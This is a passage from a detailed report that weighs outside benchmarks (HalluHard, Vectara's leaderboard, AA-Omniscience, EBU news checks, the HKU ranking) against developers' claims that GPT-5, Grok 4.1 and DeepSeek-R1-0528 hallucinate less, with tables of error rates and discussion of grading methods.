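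GPT-5.2 and Seed2.0 Pro scored almost the same on SimpleQA Verified (36.8% and 36.0%), yet Seed2.0 Pro made more than three times as many errors per claim in its biographies. The most likely explanation is that Seed2.0 Pro more readily includes details it can't reproduce reliably, though ByteDance doesn't report answer lengths, which would help to check this. The same difference probably explains much of GPT-5's advantage over o3, which also had about as much factual knowledge as GPT-5.

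Most of these models have such low rates on the two LongFact sets that the sets can barely distinguish them. The six from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have rates between 0.3% and 2.1%, and a grader's mistakes could easily change their order.

For a broader ranking, a University of Hong Kong team led by Jack Jiang compared 37 models on how well they avoided factual errors and stayed consistent with the context they were given. HKU reported that GPT-5 (Thinking) came first and GPT-5 (Auto), which chooses between fast and slow answers, came second, ahead of the Claude 4 Opus models. The ranking does not show how far GPT-5's error rate had fallen from o3's.

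### What a full repetition would need

Anyone can download the LongFact and FActScore prompts, and OpenAI published its instructions for listing and checking claims. An outsider could so rebuild most of the original test if o3 is still available as the grader. The main step would be to run gpt-5-thinking, o3 and GPT-4o on the same prompts and give all their answers to the same grader.

A careful repetition would include the rate both with and without "unsure" claims, since OpenAI didn't say how it counted them. It would also include the number of claims per answer and the share of biographies each model declined to write. A second grading model from another developer would help too, because it would be less likely to make the same mistakes as o3.

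Confirming a large fall would be much easier than confirming "over 5 times". Suppose the true rates on LongFact-Concepts are the ones OpenAI reported without search, 1.1% for gpt-5-thinking and 5.9% for o3. Checking 2,000 claims from each model would then give a ratio of 5.4, with a 95% interval from about 3.4 to 8.4. With 20,000 claims each, the interval would still include ratios below 5, running from about 4.7 to 6.2. Both would be wider in practice because errors cluster within answers.

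A university group could afford automatic checking. Zhao and colleagues measured a cost of 49 cents per answer for SAFE, so checking 500 answers from each of the three models would cost about $735. An o3 grader with a browser would cost more, and the largest expense would probably be paying people to check a sample of the grader's verdicts on each model.

Outsiders can't repeat the tests on production prompts, because OpenAI and xAI keep those prompts private. They can repeat the biography half of xAI's test of Grok 4.1, because its 500 names are public. But xAI didn't publish its grader, so a repetition could show only whether Grok 4.1 still makes about a third as many errors as Grok 4 Fast under someone else's grading rules.

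### Citations in literature reviews

The clearest outside evidence that hallucination fell concerns citations. In Akari Asai's offline test of literature reviews, which *Nature* reported, GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong and made about half as many citation errors as GPT-4o. If the two models cited similar numbers of papers, GPT-4o got nearly four in five wrong.

Like OpenAI's launch figures, Asai's test showed a reduction against an older model. But that model was GPT-4o, which did best of the older models on LongFact, and the test did not cover o3. The absolute rate in Asai's test was also more than ten times the highest error rate that OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking on LongFact and FActScore prompts.

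Part of the reason is that a citation contains a title, several names, a year and usually a journal, and a mistake in any of them can send the reader to the wrong paper or to none. A model writing from memory can describe a finding correctly and still cite a paper that doesn't exist.

Koellinger and Ugot report even higher rates in a later test of the same kind, *Zero hallucinated citations*, but they have a commercial interest in the result. They compared their research tool SciWeave with general models on 100 questions from ScholarQABench, Asai and others' test of long scientific answers with citations, published in *Nature*. They report that GPT-5.2 hallucinated 59% of the papers it cited and Claude Opus 4.6 62%, while SciWeave hallucinated none.

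The gap between this 59% and GPT-5's 39% isn't reliable evidence that OpenAI's models got worse between August and December 2025, because the questions and the rules for a bad citation differed. A test that ran both models under the same rules suggests that they improved.

### HalluHard

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) designed the questions in *HalluHard* to stay difficult even for models with web search. They argue that earlier tests leave too little room for improvement, partly because topics like LongFact's are well documented online.

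The test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. A model playing the user writes two follow-ups to each opening question, so every conversation contains three answers. Each request includes an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim.

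For the three subjects with citations, Fan and colleagues graded the answers as follows:

1. A model extracts claims that come with a citation, and the researchers sample five from each answer.
2. Another model searches for the cited source in up to five rounds, opening full web pages and PDFs where necessary.
3. GPT-5-mini, with reasoning on, decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it fully supports the claim.

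A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails on either point. In programming, where answers rarely cite sources, the judge checks the whole answer and fails it if even one package, import or function is invented.

| Hallucination rate | Average | Medicine | Research | Law | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 46.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 32.2% |
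| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 38.2% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% | 31.7% |

Fan and colleagues tested neither o3 nor GPT-4o, so their results can't confirm or refute OpenAI's August comparisons. They did find one drop between generations. Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking's average hallucination rate was 17% lower than GPT-5-thinking's, and it was lower in all four subjects. OpenAI reported a smaller improvement for GPT-5.2 without search, with 5.5% fewer answers containing errors, but it compared the model with GPT-5.1 on ordinary ChatGPT requests.

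Reasoning effort also affected hallucination rates. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Moving from medium to high cut the rate by 23%, more than the average reduction from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 at medium effort. A developer that runs its new model at a higher setting than the old one, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1, can therefore show a much lower rate from the setting alone. Claude Opus 4.5's rate barely changed, staying between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting.

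#### What the high rates consist of

Fan and colleagues counted a claim as a hallucination unless the cited source supported it, so these rates can include true statements. Suppose an answer cites one paper for ten claims. The paper supports six, contradicts one and doesn't mention the other three, which are true. Under their rule, the hallucination rate is 40%. With OpenAI's grader, which marked a claim false only when there was evidence against it, the rate would be 10%.

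One of the researchers' examples shows how a real source can hide a mistake. A model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and was cited correctly, but SimpleQA uses questions whose answers should not change over time.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference didn't exist or had wrong details. Subtracting that share from the total leaves the share of claims whose reference was real and correctly cited but didn't support them.

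| Research questions | Bad reference | Sound reference, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2's bad references but barely changed the share of its claims that misreported a real source. Claude improved on both measures. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models' choice of sources explains the difference, since GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers and Claude more often cited encyclopaedic pages. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from search results, so GPT-5.2 may have cited papers after seeing only a summary.

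Like Koellinger and Ugot's 59%, the 6.4% concerns bad references from GPT-5.2. The gap is so large that their version of the model was probably writing without search.

Grader mistakes can't account for rates this high. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers, and the automatic judge agreed with them on 97% of the references and 88% of the content verdicts. Even if every disagreement over content was a false alarm, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate with search on research questions would still be around 40%. The check was small, though, and covered only one of the four subjects.

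Fan and colleagues say that judging a fixed number of claims per answer stops a model from improving its score by saying less. But a model can still improve its score by making vaguer claims, so this method doesn't fully replace measuring recall.

This test is also harder than OpenAI's because it requires citations and runs over several turns. Having to cite sources makes it difficult for a model to keep to safe generalities. This may be why GPT-5 mini, which had the fewest errors per claim in ByteDance's biographies, did much worse than GPT-5.2 here, at 75.9% against 58.8% with little or no reasoning. In the three subjects with citations, error rates rose with each turn, partly because models repeated their earlier mistakes. About 9% of the wrong references in GPT-5-thinking's first answers came up again later, as did 20% of those from GPT-5.2 without reasoning. LongFact and FActScore prompts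 are single requests, so they can't be used to measure errors that spread through a conversation.

Chen and colleagues, the Meta team, also used Factory, which, like HalluHard, is a set of difficult prompts. Leading models reached a precision of only about 40% on these human-verified prompts, or an error rate of about 60%, without any requirement to cite sources.

### Answers about the news

Public broadcasters ran one of the largest outside checks of everyday answers. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how professional journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers to questions about current affairs in 14 languages. The answers came from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity.

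The German broadcaster DW, which took part in the testing, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% contained major factual errors. A BBC/EBU toolkit defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. The journalists also checked whether an answer gave enough context and separated fact from opinion. An answer could therefore have a significant issue without containing a false statement, so the 45% isn't a hallucination rate.

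The broadcasters' 20% figure is closer to OpenAI's response-level rate on production prompts, which was 20.6% for GPT-4o. But the broadcasters pooled results from four assistants made by different companies, and news is a hard subject because facts change quickly and reports conflict.

The study can't be read as a test of GPT-5, because many of the ChatGPT answers may predate the model. The EBU published it on October 21, 2025, about ten weeks after GPT-5's release, and organising 22 newsrooms takes time. The study followed up earlier BBC research to see whether the assistants had improved, and the EBU concluded that they still routinely misrepresented the news. That conclusion is about the absolute error rate across products, so one company's new model could still make fewer mistakes than its last.

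### Short questions and guessing

Outside tests of short questions cover more models, and they help explain the results on long answers because they separate wrong answers from refusals to guess. Fan and colleagues included a small test of this kind, writing 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers and others about things that didn't exist, such as a mountain called Everbriar. Models tended to decline questions about invented artworks and papers but guess about obscure real ones. The researchers suspect that real items leave faint traces in the training text, making models more likely to guess.

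They also found that GPT-5.2 declined significantly more questions with reasoning on than off. DeepSeek's models declined fewer with reasoning on, so reasoning doesn't reliably make a model more cautious.

Omniscience, a much larger test from the comparison company Artificial Analysis, has about 6,000 questions, 600 of them public. Its main score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for a refusal, on a scale from −100 to 100. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that only three models scored above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's new model scored 13 and was one of four models out of 40 with a positive score.

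GPT-5.5 shows that a model can be accurate without being cautious. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, it had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Artificial Analysis calculates that rate only over the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so the 86% doesn't mean that most of its answers were wrong. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 got 57 right and about 37 wrong and declined about 6. Subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones gives it a score of about 20.

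Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%. Out of 100 questions, a model with that rate and only 50% accuracy would get 18 wrong and decline 32, for a score of 32. It would answer fewer questions correctly than GPT-5.5 but still be safer to rely on for isolated facts.

OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 makes 23% fewer false claims than GPT-5.4 in flagged conversations doesn't conflict with these results, because a model can leave uncertain facts out of a long answer.

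Later models have improved on this test. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page had GPT-6 Astra in first place with 44. That score means its right answers exceeded its wrong ones by 44 per 100 questions, so it answered at most 28% wrongly. That spring, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience Index* page had listed xAI's Grok 4.20 with the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 17%. This suggests xAI's later models often decline to answer when they don't know, but it isn't evidence about the biographies Grok 4.1 wrote.

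Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 answered 55.8% of questions correctly from memory on Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, close to the 55% OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking on SimpleQA. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory, though this score doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals. Neither FACTS nor Omniscience measures errors in long answers, so neither directly tests the reductions OpenAI and xAI announced.

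### How a fall can be real while rates stay high

A developer's 1% error rate and an outsider's 50% can both be right, even for the same model, because the rate depends heavily on how many of the claims are hard to get right. Suppose every claim is either a well-documented fact or an obscure detail. The older model gets 4% of the well-documented facts wrong and the newer one 0.5%. On obscure details, the older model is wrong 80% of the time and the newer one 40%.

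| Share of claims about obscure details | Older model | Newer model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 5.3-fold |
| 10% | 11.6% | 4.5% | 2.6-fold |
| 90% | 72.4% | 36.1% | 2.0-fold |

The newer model hallucinates less than the older one in every row, and the rows differ only in the questions asked. On questions with few obscure details, its hallucination rate is below 1%, less than a fifth of the older model's. On questions with many, its rate is half the older model's, but more than a third of its claims are still wrong.

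The inputs are invented, but the pattern resembles the published results. With browsing on, the reduction from o3 to gpt-5-thinking was more than sixfold on LongFact-Concepts but less than threefold on production prompts, and Asai found a roughly twofold reduction in citation errors. The tests used different graders, and Asai's baseline wasn't o3, so other causes also contribute to the differences. Still, a fivefold reduction on LongFact is no reason to expect the same on specialist questions, and a smaller reduction there wouldn't prove that the LongFact figure was wrong.

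Stricter counting similarly raises absolute hallucination rates. Requiring a cited source to support each claim increases the number of errors counted for both models, which can obscure the difference between them if the newer model is no better at reporting what its sources contain.

A developer could make its figures much easier to apply to other topics by publishing separate rates for well-known and obscure subjects, as Min and colleagues did with the original FActScore.

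## Did the claims about summarising and rewriting hold up?

DeepSeek's main claim held up on the best-known public test of summaries. In May 2025 the company said that R1-0528, an update to its reasoning model R1, hallucinated about 45% to 50% less when rewriting and summarising. On Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which ranks models by how closely their summaries follow a source, 14.3% of the original R1's summaries contained a hallucination, compared with 7.7% of R1-0528's, a reduction of 46%. However, many of the original R1's errors were true statements that the source didn't contain. Several leading models, including GPT-5, later had much higher rates on a harder version of the test.

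### What DeepSeek claimed

The percentage comes from a post on WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform. GDN Online reports that it covered tasks such as rewriting and summarising, and Global Neighbours' *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT* adds reading comprehension. In its English release note, DeepSeek (2025) wrote only "Reduced hallucinations". The model's description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, also mentions a reduced rate without giving a number. Neither the two documents nor the press accounts name a test set or give an absolute rate, so the claim would fit a fall from 14% to 7% or from 2% to 1%.

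The user supplies a text in all three tasks, so the claim is about faithfulness to that text. A true statement that is not in the text counts as an error, as it does in Google's FACTS Grounding test.

DeepSeek's own results don't suggest that the update improved factual recall. Its benchmark table, reposted in the Chinese blog article *DeepSeek 更新 DeepSeek-R1-0528,性能强劲直追OpenAI o3*, shows the share of correct answers on SimpleQA falling from 30.1% to 27.8%. The table doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so the share may have fallen because the model guessed less.

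### How Vectara's leaderboard works

Vectara gave each model about 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and asked for a concise summary of each that used only the text provided. Its own checking model, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then compared each summary with its source and scored it from 0 to 1. Vectara counts a summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the share of such summaries. This is a response-level rate, so a summary with one unsupported word can count the same as one that is half invented.

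Like FActScore, the leaderboard leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a rate of 1.1% but summarised only 89.5% of the documents. Both versions of R1 summarised all of them, so refusals can't explain DeepSeek's improvement.

Vectara sells access to HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its own Mockingbird model ranked fifth on the August 2025 list. The company benefits if customers believe that hallucinations are common and that HHEM catches them better than other checkers do. It has no obvious reason to favour one version of R1 over the other.

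### Did the error rate halve?

The table shows DeepSeek's models on the August 2025 list, in order of release.

| Model | Summaries with a hallucination | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | 3.9% | 88 words |
| R1, January 2025 | 14.3% | 77 words |
| V3-0324, March 2025 | 8.0% | 79 words |
| R1-0528, May 2025 | 7.7% | 139 words |
| V3.1, August 2025 | 5.5% | 78 words |

The 46% reduction falls within DeepSeek's range of 45% to 50%. With roughly 1,000 documents, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%, so the result supports "about half" but nothing more precise.

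The two results may not be fully independent. Vectara had published the source documents for this version of the test and had drawn attention to R1's 14.3% hallucination rate months earlier. DeepSeek could have used the same documents for its own measurement or trained the update on similar ones, and it hasn't said whether it did either.

R1-0528 also achieved its lower rate with summaries 80% longer than R1's, although longer answers usually contain more errors. If errors grow in proportion to length, R1-0528's rate per word would be about 70% lower than R1's. But a long summary of a short article may copy more of it, which makes it easier to stay faithful. Vectara also asked for a concise summary, which a long one is not.

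The choice of baseline matters here, as it did for GPT-5. DeepSeek released V3, which has no reasoning step, a month before R1, and V3's rate was 3.9%. R1-0528 reversed a little under two thirds of the increase from V3 to R1, but its rate was still twice V3's.

### What was R1 adding?

Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* gives the example of a two-sentence article that names the hosts of the programme *Weekly Idol*. R1's summary described the programme as a South Korean television show. It is South Korean, but that isn't in the article, so the summary counts as hallucinated. In another example, the article reported that police had found "plants" in a grow house, and R1 wrote "cannabis". Vectara calls such additions "benign", meaning that general knowledge or common sense supports them and a reader would accept or even welcome them.

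To find out how common they were, Vectara randomly chose 50 articles for which HHEM had accepted only one of the two summaries, R1's or V3's, and had five people review both.

| Summaries out of 50 | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 46 | 19 |
| Benign only | 33 | 7 |
| Not benign | 13 | 12 |

Almost the whole difference between the models in this sample came from benign additions. Of R1's errors, 72% were benign, though Vectara warned that the way it chose articles may have inflated that share. If the share applied to all of R1's summaries on the leaderboard, benign additions would account for about 10 of its 14.3 points. R1-0528 could then have achieved its entire improvement by dropping about two thirds of those additions, without making fewer false statements. Vectara published no similar breakdown for R1-0528, so the leaderboard can't show whether the update also reduced false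 statements.

The gap between R1 and V3 was much smaller with other checkers. In *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, Vectara had pairs of general-purpose language models judge the same summaries, using a method from Google's FACTS work.

| Checker | R1 | V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 14.3% | 3.9% | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 1.6 |
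| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.4 |

R1 scored as less faithful than V3 on all four checkers, but the size of the gap varied greatly. The most likely reason is that language models tend not to flag benign additions. On the 50 R1 summaries that people had reviewed, a language model asked whether each summary contained hallucinations matched the human verdict only 14% of the time. When Vectara instructed it to work sentence by sentence, agreement rose to 78%.

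HHEM agreed with the reviewers on 88% of R1's summaries, which Vectara presents as a reason to use its product. This is weak evidence, because a checker that called all 50 summaries hallucinated would have scored 92%. On V3's summaries, HHEM scored 70%, against 62% for a checker that accepted every summary. A later Vectara paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, cites the limits of existing detectors as the reason for building another, FaithJudge, which gives a language model human-labelled hallucinations as examples.

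Vectara also tested whether reasoning caused R1's extra errors. It gave R1's reasoning about each article to V3 and asked V3 for the summary. V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%, and it fell to 1.5% when Vectara just told V3 to think step by step. Vectara therefore suspects that something in R1's training caused the errors. The results for R1-0528 are consistent with this. It reasons at greater length than R1, using about 23,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, up from 12,000, but it hallucinated less in summaries.

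### GPT-5, o3 and Grok on two sets of documents

GPT-5 also improved greatly on o3, as OpenAI had reported, in Vectara's tests on summarising short documents. At high reasoning effort it had a hallucination rate of 1.4%, against 6.8% for o3, a reduction of 79%. But as on the LongFact prompts, GPT-4o had already done about as well, at 1.5%. TechRadar ran the headline *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* for a difference of about one summary in a thousand. At minimal effort, GPT-5's rate was 4.9%, more than three times GPT-4o's, so the effort setting mattered more than the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

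In November 2025 Vectara replaced the test because the best models' scores had become very close. The new set has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields including law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are complex texts, such as a passage from a reference manual on how a processor starts up. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

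| Model | Short documents, August 2025 | Longer documents, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.4% at high effort, 4.9% at minimal | Above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model | 2.4% | Above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (January), 7.7% (May) | Above 10%, version not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |

Vectara's announcement doesn't discuss o3, so it can't show whether GPT-5's large advantage survived the change. Grok 4.1 came out three months after the August list, and the announcement discusses only its predecessor, Grok 4. Even a good score for Grok 4.1 would be weak evidence for xAI's claims, which were about answers researched on the web rather than summaries of a supplied text.

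As well as changing the documents, Vectara wrote a stricter prompt, which limits a summary to 20% of the original's length and tells the model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge. The judge may also have changed. The August list used HHEM-2.1, whereas DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's page about the project, lists HHEM-2.3 as the current version. The rise in GPT-5's rate therefore can't be attributed to longer documents alone, although Vectara did find higher rates for longer and more complex articles within the new set.

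A stricter judge by itself would probably have raised every model's rate, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's hardly changed. It ranked behind more than 40 other models on the short documents, including GPT-5 at high effort, but had the lowest rate on the new set. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. This may be because models built to reason are more inclined to draw conclusions from a text, which the new prompt forbids, but Vectara didn't test this explanation.

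For someone choosing a model, the type of document matters at least as much as a developer's stated reduction. GPT-5's 1.4% hallucination rate may be a fair guide to summaries of short news stories, but a company that summarises contracts or technical manuals has more reason to expect rates like those on the new set.

### A second opinion from Hong Kong

The University of Hong Kong ranking that GPT-5 (Thinking) led also measured faithfulness, without using Vectara's leaderboard. HKU's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025) covers 20 general-purpose models, 15 reasoning models and two that combine both modes. Jack Jiang's team gave each model a "factual" score based on questions about real-world information, including some with false statements or contradictory premises. They also gave each model a "faithful" score based on whether it followed instructions and stayed consistent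 with the text it had been given.

| Score out of 100, higher is better | Factual | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 80 |
| o3 | 49 | 100 |
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | 72 | 100 |
| Grok 4 | 71 | 80 |

The team also found R1 less faithful than V3. R1 fell 32 points short of a perfect score and V3 fell 20 short. That ratio of 1.6 is much closer to the language-model judges' results than to HHEM's. R1 did slightly better than V3 on factual questions, so its weakness was specific to following a text and instructions. R1 ranked joint 20th overall and V3 joint 14th.

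The gap between 68 and 80 may come from only three test items. Every faithful score in the ranking is a multiple of 4, which is what a test of 25 equally weighted items would produce. The HKU announcement doesn't say how the team graded the answers. HKU's faithful score also penalises formatting errors and missed instructions, which Vectara doesn't measure, and that difference may be why o3 got a perfect score on HKU's test but hallucinated in 6.8% of Vectara's summaries.

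The announcement, published on September 9, also doesn't specify which version of R1 the team tested. R1-0528 had been out for more than three months, so it could have been either. If the team tested R1-0528, the update was still less faithful than V3, as on Vectara's short documents. The result isn't evidence about the update if the team tested the original. Either way, HKU doesn't provide the before-and-after comparison needed to test DeepSeek's claim, and Vectara's 14.3% and 7.7% remain the most direct outside evidence for it.
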